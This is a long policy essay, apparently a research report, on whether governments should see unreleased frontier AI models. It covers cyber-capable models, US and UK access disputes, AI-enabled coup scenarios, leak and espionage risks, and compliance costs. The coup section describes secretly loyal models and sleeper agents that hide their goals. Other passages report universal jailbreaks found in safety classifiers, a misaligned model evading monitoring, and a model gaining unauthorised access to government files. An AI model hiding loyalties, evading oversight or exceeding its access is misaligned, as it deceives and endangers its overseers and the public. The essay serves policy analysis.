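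The information must also reach someone who can act on it. The order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told CIO Dive that neither AI nor cybersecurity was a core competency of the department. Congress created the National Cyber Director's office to oversee the executive branch's response to cyber issues, but an article in Lawfare questions whether the office was leading the response to Mythos.

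### Whether companies already volunteer enough

Opponents of a new duty can point out that Anthropic was already voluntarily discussing Mythos Preview with US officials when it announced the model. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that the two companies gave staff of a House committee separate classified briefings later in April. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. NIST says developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

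The government was talking with the companies before its agencies had access to the models. On 28 April, three weeks after Anthropic had announced access for some 50 private organisations, Axios reported that the two companies were still working with federal agencies on access to their cyber models. The government caused some of the delay. In May the White House was still drafting guidance to let agencies get around a designation that hindered their adoption of Anthropic's new models. A disclosure law would not have removed that obstacle.

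A voluntary system also leaves out developers that decline to join. In June, Meta was the only major US developer without an agreement to share its models for federal review, according to The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. Meta had launched its Muse Spark model in April and had stayed outside the arrangement for nearly two years after OpenAI and Anthropic joined. Informal pressure from the administration, sent by email, was enough to get the company to say publicly that it hoped to sign soon.

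The Mythos case is weak evidence for relying on companies' goodwill, because Anthropic wanted the world to know about the model and its plan depended on telling other organisations. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its model might prefer to keep quiet.

### Offensive use by the state

A government that sees a model early can also use it for cyberattacks. A software flaw is useful to a spy agency only until the software's maker fixes it. Anthropic said that its talks with US officials covered the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities", but did not elaborate. The White House considered involving the National Security Agency (NSA) when it was planning its review in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. Under the final order, the NSA's director determines which models are covered. The agency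 both protects American government networks and spies on foreign ones, so it has a conflict of interest whether or not it has ever withheld a flaw that one of these models found.

Giving the government early access can also delay access for everyone else. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable as long as they lack the best tools, while attackers keep attacking. The order partly answers this objection, because the government will also seek early access for selected operators of critical infrastructure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane* supports early access for these operators because defenders increasingly need frontier models. If officials kept the model to themselves for the month, defenders would be worse off than if the company had given them access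 directly.

### Beyond cyberattacks

All of this evidence concerns hacking. Ee and Kraprayoon expect that time to adapt will also be needed in other fields, such as biology and persuasion, because rapid change could overwhelm institutions there too. They accept that the speed and timing will differ.

Those differences greatly affect how useful a head start of weeks would be. The model that finds a software flaw can often help to fix it, and testers can confirm many flaws within minutes by making the program crash. There is no comparable quick fix when a model helps someone make a pathogen. Preparing would require vaccines, stockpiles and disease surveillance, which take far longer than a month, and officials would find it harder to confirm the danger. Warning them at the start of internal use might still help with biological risks, but 30 days of access before release would probably achieve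 little. The order is consistent with this assessment, since its classified tests measure only cyber capabilities.

### Which government should see

A few companies under US jurisdiction make the leading American models, so any surprise these models cause in other countries will come from abroad. Britain had largely avoided such surprises through AISI, which tested Mythos Preview in April and GPT-6 Astra before its release, but AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1.

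The National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold new models from AISI, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said that Washington wanted to secure American systems before partner countries saw the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's report, which Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, described the request as a change of policy.

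Washington had a reason to go first, because a model or its findings could leak from each additional agency given access. But British banks and hospitals run much of the same software as American ones. If the American review took all the time before launch, Britain would learn of a new capability on the same day as everyone else, which is the surprise the policy is meant to spare the United States. The danger to allies was real. In the week of the request, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

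The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. NDTV Profit reports that Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change. He also announced that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. Britain wants the time to do this kind of defensive work.

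The reversal allows companies to share their models but does not require them to. In June the US government had already gone beyond requests by ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. Britain therefore needs the consent of both the company and the US government. A British disclosure law could compel a company that does business in Britain, but it could not stop the United States from forbidding it to comply.

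## The argument from private power

An unreleased model could also help the people who control it gain power. Suppose five executives have sole use of a model far stronger than any available to their competitors or any government. They could ask it to plan the takeover of a market, run a propaganda campaign or break into military computers. Outsiders might notice the effects, but would have no reason to suspect a model they had never heard of. Supporters of government visibility conclude that somebody outside the company should know who uses such a model and for what.

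*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three hypothetical ways a small group, or even one person, might seize control of a state, including an established democracy. All three require AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. AI systems were far below that level when the report came out in April 2025. They have since come closest in hacking, if Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview are right. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, but they think it most plausible that such a person would start out wanting much less.

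### Three routes to seizing power

Even a dictator now needs soldiers, civil servants and workers to cooperate, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that obeyed one person would remove this limit. Davidson and colleagues worry most about autonomous weapons that replace soldiers, but loyal systems in civilian offices could also carry out surveillance and censorship, or keep the economy running during a general strike. A government would have to install these systems itself, so it would already know about them, but the legislature, the courts and the public might not.

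Something similar could happen inside an AI company. Employees who see wrongdoing can refuse to help or tell a regulator, but Davidson and colleagues point out that a company could use AI to develop weapons without workers who might do either. Governments therefore lose an informal source of information as companies automate their research. Anthropic has documented some of this automation in ratings of its own research work.

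Another route is a secret loyalty, where a model appears to serve its users or the law but covertly serves one person. A chief executive might direct the company's AI systems to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones until a military adopted one of them. Researchers have built proof-of-concept "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Nobody has documented an executive building a secret loyalty into a commercial model.

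A secretly loyal model could do harm well before any army used it if officials relied on its advice. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) describes a letter that two senior Democrats in Congress sent to the White House in October. The letter followed reports that President Trump had spent hours using Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, during a meeting with Musk in December 2025, and had asked it how Venezuelans might react if American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. US forces seized Maduro weeks later. No evidence has emerged that Grok determined the operation. The lawmakers warned that a privately controlled chatbot's answers could be manipulated. That risk is a reason to audit such a model, though their warning is not evidence that anyone had tampered with Grok.

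The third route is exclusive access, which matters most for unreleased models. The other two require governments or armies to adopt AI, whereas this one can begin entirely on a company's own computers. Executives could reserve the best model for themselves, citing security or productivity. They might then use it to plan political strategy, find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards or take control of military robots. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so controlling a fraction of the armed forces might be enough.

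They also estimate how much labour such a group could command. By 2030 the largest AI company might have computing power equal to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of capacity, for a total of roughly 10²³ operations a second. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level worker. The estimate depends on that assumption about efficiency, but even the low figure is far more than any company's present research staff.

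Exclusive access has a partial precedent. Only Anthropic could use Mythos Preview before it shared the model with its partners, and nothing suggests that anyone at the company misused it.

Stix and colleagues describe a slower process that doesn't require a coup, in which a company that automates its research keeps widening its lead and sells less of its best technology. They call the result "unconstrained and undetected power accumulation" and suggest that it could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly. This scenario is also hypothetical, and competition makes it less likely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share the lead in the United States, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. As long as their models remain similarly capable, no single group has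 sole use of a much stronger one. Davidson and colleagues agree that the risk is much higher with one leading project, though they still consider it serious with several.

### What outsiders would have to know

Capability scores would show that a model could help someone seize power, but not that anyone was trying to. An outsider would need to know who has access to detect an attempt. It is hard to use a model for a conspiracy when hundreds of researchers work with it every day, so a sudden restriction to a few executives would be a warning sign, especially if their version had no safeguards. Records of what those people asked the model to do would reveal even more.

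The share of computing power a company uses internally is another clue. Running millions of copies of a model takes chips that could otherwise serve paying customers, and the company would have to explain why it was giving up that revenue. Finally, outsiders would need to know whether an independent party audits the model's instructions. Davidson and colleagues want such audits to cover the training data and code too, because a secret loyalty need not appear in any written instruction. They also want security that holds against the company's own senior executives.

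State laws require almost none of this. The quarterly summaries cover only catastrophic risk, and a plan to swing an election would not meet the acts' definition of it. A model that secretly served the chief executive arguably would not meet it either, because the model would not have evaded its developer's control.

Self-reporting is also less reliable for this risk than for accidents. A company that fears losing control of a model has some reason to tell the truth about it, but an executive plotting to abuse one would lie. A company's reports are useful only if someone else can confirm them, for instance from a cloud provider's bills, access logs that executives cannot edit, or an audit. The government also needs the reports while the model is still in internal use, because by release its owners have already had their period of sole use.

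### When officials are the danger

The main objection is that visibility gives information, and perhaps the model itself, to people who may be more dangerous than the company, since a president, unlike a chief executive, commands an army. Davidson and colleagues partly concede the point by listing heads of state and military officials alongside AI executives as the most likely leaders of a coup.

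Executive Order 14409 makes this concern concrete in the United States. Under the order, developers and the government together choose "trusted partners" who may use a powerful model before the public can. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly granting this status to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to its Democratic counterpart. It also imagines the president holding back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family has invested. The Center's article presents both examples as hypothetical, and neither it nor the critics who have gone to court document such a case, though secrecy about the partners makes one hard to find.

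Unease about official discretion extends beyond the left. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute told PBS that the order was "a step in the right direction", but he was concerned about its vague description of how models are chosen for scrutiny. A company out of favour could not easily tell whether officials had picked its model because of the model's abilities or the owner's politics.

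In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the defense secretary designated it a supply-chain risk. AI Central's *Power Moves* reports that a federal judge, Rita Lin, later vacated the designation, ruling that it was unlawful retaliation against protected speech, while a second case under a different statute remained pending. The government did not need early access to a model to do this. But the case shows that companies can check state power, just as the state can check theirs, and that officials may punish them for trying. Detailed knowledge of a company's unreleased products would give the government one more means of pressure.

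The objection also assumes that the company and the state are opponents, which they may not be. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the order lets the White House and a few leading developers jointly control who gets advanced models, possibly indefinitely. It says the companies gain protection from smaller competitors, and the president gains a way to reward allies and punish enemies. The drafting of the framework that implements the order partly fits this account. Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received a draft and jointly submitted edits, while Fortune (2026) reported in August that much of the industry still did not know which models it covered. But it is ordinary practice to consult the companies that would have to hand over their models, so the edits alone do not prove collusion.

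### The lawsuit over the unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by 1 August 2026 but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains that the document should contain the confidentiality, insider-risk and nondisclosure rules that apply while the government has a company's model. These rules would restrain an official who wanted to misuse the model, but the public cannot check how strict they are.

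Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants, the criteria for access and the legal authority for the scheme, but not the classified tests or thresholds. The complaint argues that secret rules prevent every ordinary check, because Congress cannot oversee terms it has not seen, courts "cannot review action they cannot identify", and excluded companies cannot learn why they were excluded. Later that month, Semafor reported, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework.

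The government refused on 30 October to release the records, despite an agreement it had reached with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny, a little-known website, gives the most detailed account in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which describes the government's letter and its index of the records. The government withheld all 60 pages. Seven are the framework, and seven are a draft executive order that discusses legal authority. The other 46 are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before its release.

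The government has a stronger case for withholding the list of partners than for withholding the framework. It says it derived the list from confidential customer lists, which suggests that the names came from the companies and not from political allies, although officials still had to clear them. Publishing the list would also show foreign spies which organisations held a powerful hacking tool. The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified information, yet in August a White House official had described it as unclassified. Either somebody classified it later or the two positions conflict.

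Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed. The government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which courts have treated as harder to overcome than other privileges, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. The lawsuit therefore documents secrecy about who gets early access, but not favouritism.

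### Whether more recipients would help

Supporters of visibility reply that a company should report to several bodies, so that no single official controls the information. Davidson and colleagues recommend technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

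The reply works only if the recipients are independent. Suppose each of three bodies has a 50% chance of noticing and exposing an abuse. If they act independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. If all three answer to a president who wants the abuse hidden, that chance may be close to zero.

Adding federal agencies therefore does little to restrain a president. CAISI, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. But two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The center has also stopped publishing its research. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress the center's findings to please the industry, while others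 think closer ties to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

Courts and legislatures are more independent, but they too have limits. Judge Lin's ruling shows that a court can undo retaliation, but only after the government has acted and a company has been willing to sue. Congress can demand documents without waiting for a lawsuit, but may not want to confront a president of the majority's own party. That could change in January 2027, when Democrats take power in Congress. State agencies do not answer to the president, and California's agency already receives summaries about internal use, so a state could ask for access lists and computing shares without creating a new institution.

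What each body receives also matters. The abuse that the Center for American Progress imagines requires use of a model, or control over who else may use it. A legislative committee could not win an election just by knowing how many people had access to the model and how much computing power they used. Sharing that information widely would expose scheming by both executives and officials, at modest risk. If the model itself were shared widely, no one would have exclusive access, but more people would have the chance to misuse or steal it.

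## The objection from trade secrets, leaks and espionage

The secrecy objection to government visibility is that it could lead to leaks to competitors or theft by hostile states. Competitors might learn how a company builds its models through a public records request, a careless official or an evaluator who changes jobs. A hostile state that had failed to steal secrets from the company might steal them from a government office. The law can do a good deal about leaks to competitors, because the company can sue the competitor and a prosecutor can charge the official responsible, but it does little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

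The two fears overlap when a hostile state backs a competitor. In 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", in a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the charge, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

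### How much harm each kind of information could do

The table lists six kinds of information, roughly from least to most harmful if leaked.

| Information | Value to a competitor | Value to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| That a model exists | Warning of a coming product | A reason to target that company |
| Benchmark scores | Proof that an ability is achievable | A preview of what American agencies may soon use |
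| Share of computing power used internally | Clues to research strategy | Clues to the pace of American research |
| Training methods | Months of research saved | The same saving for its own companies |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Little, except to embarrass the company | A way to misuse the model or escape monitoring |
| Weights | A working copy, though hard to sell openly | A working copy with removable safeguards |

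Companies already publish some of the kinds of information that would do less harm if leaked. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's benchmark scores, for example, as Charnock and colleagues point out. A competitor can learn from a score that something is possible, but not how to do it.

Training methods are worth much more to a competitor, and they are easy to carry away because an idea that took a year to find may fit on one page. Weights are bulkier. A model with two trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills four terabytes, so a company can watch for very large transfers. But size alone won't stop a thief. Hackers took about four terabytes of data from Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

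How long the harm lasts also depends on what leaks. A leaked benchmark score loses most of its value when the company releases the model. A company can repair a weak safeguard once it knows about the leak, but it cannot recall stolen weights.

### Harms and remedies for internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose 15 example questions that companies should answer about the models they use internally. They do not ask for weights or source code. They group the questions into four categories and consider the harm and a remedy for each.

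To report on capabilities, a company would describe how its internal models relate to its public ones, how they score on a few benchmarks and how much of its internal computing they use. The answers could reveal its research strategy or the start of a new training run. If a company disclosed publicly that it had shifted a large share of its computing to internal work, competitors might speed up their research. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first and publishing information about model families after a short delay. Companies could publish computing figures as proportions and give the raw numbers only to recipients bound by confidentiality.

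**Usage** covers the tasks models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training code an expert reviews. Detailed answers could show competitors how a company organises its research, or give them ideas for new uses. The proposed remedy is to publish a general summary and give the details to trusted outsiders. Anthropic set a precedent when it worked with METR on a report about sabotage risk, sharing existing internal documents and answering METR's questions.

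**Safety mitigations.** A description of a company's monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore separate the methods that shape a model's behaviour from the safeguards that catch violations. Describing the methods generally reveals no specific vulnerability, so a company can do it openly. It would send details of the safeguards only to trusted recipients, through encrypted channels.

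Governance disclosures would cover which uses a company prohibits, who has access and how staff can report problems. The main harm would be to the company's reputation if its rules turn out to be weak. A competitor might also cite those rules to excuse its own. Confidential review would limit the publicity, but the paper accepts that it cannot stop a regulator from finding the company's practices inadequate. Finding inadequate practices is one purpose of visibility, so this is hardly an argument against it.

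If companies will not answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions they think carry little risk. A company would say which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond to them, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safety mitigations it uses, and what share of the changes to its training code a human expert checks. A government could learn a lot from the answers without learning how to build the model.

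Sharing confidential systems with a government can also make them safer. Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their classifiers, programs that detect prohibited requests or answers. Government testers found several ways around them, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their defences.

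The proposed remedies are weaker against espionage. Charnock and colleagues borrow them from auditing and don't test them against the record of government breaches. Encryption in transit protects a report only until it reaches the agency, and a thief may steal it from the agency's storage.

### What the law protects

In American law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A company can give such information to an agency in confidence without losing trade secret protection, but it generally loses that protection if the information becomes public.

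The federal Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court widened this exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). An agency no longer has to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm, at least where the owner customarily keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, forbids federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority.

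The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets different rules for published and confidential documents. A company may redact the documents it has to publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns permit, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must also keep the original for five years, and the attorney general could seek it in a dispute over the redaction.

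Confidential incident reports and the quarterly summaries are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the internal-use reports to staff with "a specific need to know". Before passing an incident report to the legislature or the federal government, officials must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the office will also publish an anonymous, aggregated account of incidents each year. Because there are so few large developers, readers may still be able to guess which company an incident concerns.

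Redaction is harder when the secret belongs to somebody else, such as a supplier of training data. Martinez explains in a law review that a developer may breach a nondisclosure agreement by redacting too little or face regulatory penalties by redacting too much. A clearer rule on suppliers' secrets would help, but the problem arises more with publication than with confidential reporting.

Secrecy is also a limited defence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed SB 53, argues that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI. The report would let companies publish general information about risks, but specific vulnerabilities would go first to those who can fix them. It also argues that the industry can still become more transparent without sacrificing security or trade secrets.

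Together, these rules address most of the concern about secrets reaching competitors, as long as companies report in confidence. An official or evaluator could still break the law, or remember a useful idea after moving to a competitor. But employees who move between AI companies probably take more knowledge with them than anyone could learn from a summary.

### Breaches of government files

The government's record is worse against spies and hackers. In 2015, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, disclosed the theft of records from its background investigations. In *Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident*, Schumach (2015) said that the breach had affected 21.5 million people and that an estimated 5.6 million of them had their fingerprints stolen, up from an earlier estimate of 1.1 million.

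Some of the stolen files included findings from background investigators' interviews, and the Press Herald noted that a foreign intelligence service could use the stolen information to recruit spies. A list of the employees who can use a company's best model would be just as useful for that purpose. Charnock and colleagues ask only for the approximate number of people with access and their seniority. If a government needs names to check whether a few executives have reserved a model for themselves, its inspectors could read the list at the company's offices and leave it there.

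A breach at CISA in January 2024 is a closer parallel, because the files came from companies that had to describe their own weaknesses. The agency's chemical security portal held plant operators' vulnerability assessments, site security plans and details of dangerous chemicals. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* describes how an intruder broke into an Ivanti remote-access device, installed a tool for running commands on it, and used the tool several times over two days. Only days earlier, CISA had issued an alert about the flaw the intruder exploited, according to SecurityWeek's *Personal and Chemical Facility Information Potentially Accessed in CISA Hack*.

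CISA warned that the intruder might have gained access to the files, but its investigation found no evidence that any data had left the system or that the intruder had got beyond the Ivanti device. The agency had encrypted the data and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach. The case shows that a specialist security agency can fail to protect its own portal, but also that secure storage can limit the damage. It also shows the danger of keeping old files, because the portal still held the companies' submissions six months after Congress let the chemical-security programme lapse in July 2023.

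In late 2024, Chinese hackers entered the Treasury Department's unclassified system. Lyngaas reports in *Chinese hackers breached US government office that assesses foreign investments* that they breached the office that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. According to SecurityWeek, they also targeted the sanctions office and appear to have used a flaw in software from the supplier BeyondTrust. The Treasury is now responsible for running the federal clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI.

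Classified systems are harder to break into from outside, but they can leak too. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had apparently come from the NSA. Attackers then used one of them to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. A government copy of an unreleased model that is good at hacking would also be a hacking tool, so this precedent is relevant.

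### The companies' own security record

The espionage objection assumes that companies protect their secrets better than governments do. Outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. They guessed the model's web address. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used information from the Mercor breach to make the guess. About two weeks later they still had access but had not used the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it had found no evidence that they had affected its core systems.

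The Mercor breach also shows how one company's secrets can leak through another. Mercor handled data for several AI developers, and the hackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta paused its contracts with Mercor afterwards.

In October 2026, AI agents run by outside researchers broke into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), from the news aggregator AiSeek, reports that the researchers, from a group called Cathedral, reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including Slack messages and job offers. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the researchers had not reached source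 code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

These cases only partly support the claim that a hostile state could steal more easily from the government than from companies. Attackers got into both companies and agencies through suppliers or their software. But nobody reported a theft of weights in the Anthropic cases, so the company may guard its most valuable secrets much better than its business files. A government could do the same. The breaches at OPM and the Treasury show that an ordinary office network is the wrong place for weights, but they do not show how well the government would protect weights in a facility built for them.

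### Access without handing over the weights

Governments can test a model without holding a copy. In the simplest arrangement, the model runs on the company's servers and government testers send it queries. A thief who stole a tester's login could use the model but not download its weights. The company could cut off access once it noticed the theft, but the Mythos case shows that noticing may take time. The thief could do serious harm if the testers had a version without safeguards, which NIST says developers often supply.

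The thief might also try distillation, but this takes a great many of the model's answers. The joint advisory describes Chinese companies extracting billions of tokens, the pieces of words that models process, over millions of exchanges. They spread the requests across many providers to avoid detection. A thief using one government account couldn't do this, and the company could cap the number of queries. Saved transcripts would still be worth stealing, especially if they included the model's reasoning, which the advisory lists as one of the distillers' targets. An agency could reduce this risk by leaving the transcripts on the company's servers and keeping only its findings.

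Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for an assessment published in 2026. Those companies would find it hard to argue that all outside access reveals too much, though they can still object to particular recipients or to what a recipient keeps.

Testers could instead work at the company's offices, on its computers. A thief would then have to break into the company or recruit a tester, because the agency's network would hold little beyond the testers' conclusions. Vetting would matter more, since testers on site might see training methods that they couldn't discover by querying the model. Officials could also read confidential documents there without taking copies. But an agency may be unable to bring classified tests into an ordinary office or run them on a company's machines.

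A secure government copy lets the agency run secret tests without showing the company its questions. It also creates the risk of the worst possible loss, since a thief could take the whole model and run it anywhere. The law firm Wilson Sonsini interprets Executive Order 14409 as giving the federal government a pre-release copy, subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property protections, but the order's "access" could also mean only the ability to query the model. If the tests require a copy, the agency could keep it on an isolated network, let only staff with the clearances required for secret defence work handle it, and delete it afterwards.

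### When a government store adds risk

The risk added by giving a government access to a model depends on who else already has access. Suppose 50 partners can query the model, as with Mythos Preview, and each has a 1% chance of letting in an outsider in a given month. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one intrusion that month is about 39.5%. Adding a government tester with the same 1% risk raises it to 40.1%. If only the developer has access, the tester adds almost a full percentage point, and the developer has a stronger reason to object.

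Weights are different because partners who only query a model do not hold them. If the company has a 10% chance of losing the weights in a year and a government copy has an independent 5% chance of being lost, the combined risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%, which is almost half again as high as the company's risk alone. If the company's own chance is 50%, the same copy raises the total only to 52.5%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the objection is stronger for a company with good security than for one with poor security.

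Collecting every company's reports in one archive would also let a thief steal them all in a single break-in. If a thief had to break into five developers separately, and each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of getting everything would be one in 100,000. With a shared archive that had a 5% chance of being breached, it would be one in 20. The real gap is smaller, since a state able to enter one company can probably enter others, but an agency would still be safer keeping the companies' files separate, with different encryption keys.

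A government adds little risk by storing short summaries, but a great deal by storing model weights, details of unfixed weaknesses in safeguards, or detailed training methods from several companies. The risk also depends on how long it keeps the files. A report on a model that soon goes on sale loses much of its value to a thief within weeks, while a report on a shelved model could stay sensitive for years. SB 53 sets no date by which California must delete such reports.

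## The objection from compliance cost and delay

Even if a government kept every secret, companies would have to spend time and money informing it. Industry groups argue that this slows useful products and burdens small companies most. The burden includes staff time for notices and reports, computing and engineers for government tests, secure handling, legal risk, and delay. Official estimates cover only some of these, and most of the figures are for what governments would spend.

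### Staff time and government tests

The clearest official figure for companies' own work comes from a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to carry out President Biden's order. A company would have had to email the department every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to within six months. The same requirement would have applied to a company buying or building a very large computing cluster. The department would have replied with questions about the company's training plans, its security, who held the model's weights and the model's safety test results. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

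The department estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and thought that between zero and 15 companies met the thresholds. With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of one person's time; with five, each would spend 1,000 hours, or about half a full-time job. At an assumed $200 an hour, the total would be $1 million a year.

The department did not explain how it reached 5,000 hours. The proposal required companies to report the results of safety tests but not to run any, so the estimate probably leaves out the time spent on testing. When the department made the estimate, virtually no model in use had reached the threshold. Companies would have more questions to answer if more models reached it, though the department planned to update the threshold as the technology advanced. Trump repealed the underlying order four months after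 the proposal.

Neither the Commerce proposal nor the legislative analyses of California's SB 53 estimate what it costs a company to support government testers. Computing may be the smaller part of that cost. Anthropic's thousand runs of Mythos Preview on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, so 50 searches of that size would cost less than $1 million. Engineers' time is harder to spare, because they may have to prepare a version without safeguards, keep it running and help testers interpret odd results while they are trying to finish the model.

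The cost of secure handling depends on what the company shares. A quarterly summary needs little more than an encrypted channel. Classified tests may require an isolated network and staff with security clearances, although the government would pay for whatever it ran itself.

### Legal risk

A company can also be penalised for reporting late or wrongly. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for companies' chief lawyers, advises them to decide how to define terms that SB 53 leaves undefined, such as "discover", because these determine when the reporting deadlines start. It also warns about lawsuits by whistleblowers. Once an employee shows a violation of the act's protections, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions, and a court may make it pay the employee's legal fees.

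The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected to the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. It argued, in a letter reproduced in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), that vague wording could penalise developers who act responsibly and that companies would have to plan for every misuse, however speculative.

Some late changes to the bill reduced this risk. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and protected reasonable statements made in good faith. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, which made compliance easier but gave the government less visibility.

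Reporting to several states adds less work than the number of laws suggests. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A company can write each document once, but it must still track different incident deadlines and, from 2028, pay for Illinois's yearly audit.

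### What governments expect to spend

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimated that the bill would cost the state Justice Department about $1.1 million in the first budget year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. The committee assumed that the attorney general would receive and review the incident reports. In September 2025 the legislature gave that job to the Office of Emergency Services, but the Senate's floor analysis repeated the old figures, so they are a rough guide to what the final law costs the state. Neither analysis estimated what companies would spend.

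Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, large developers will pay their own costs plus a pro rata share of the state's direct and indirect costs of running the law. The text gives no dollar figure. If New York spent the $2 million a year that California expected to spend, and five developers split it equally, each would pay $400,000. That is twice what each of five companies would spend on reporting under the Commerce estimate, at $200 an hour.

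Federal testing would cost far more than reading reports. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a House draft from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. Taxpayers would provide that money, which would also pay for other work, including certifying private auditors.

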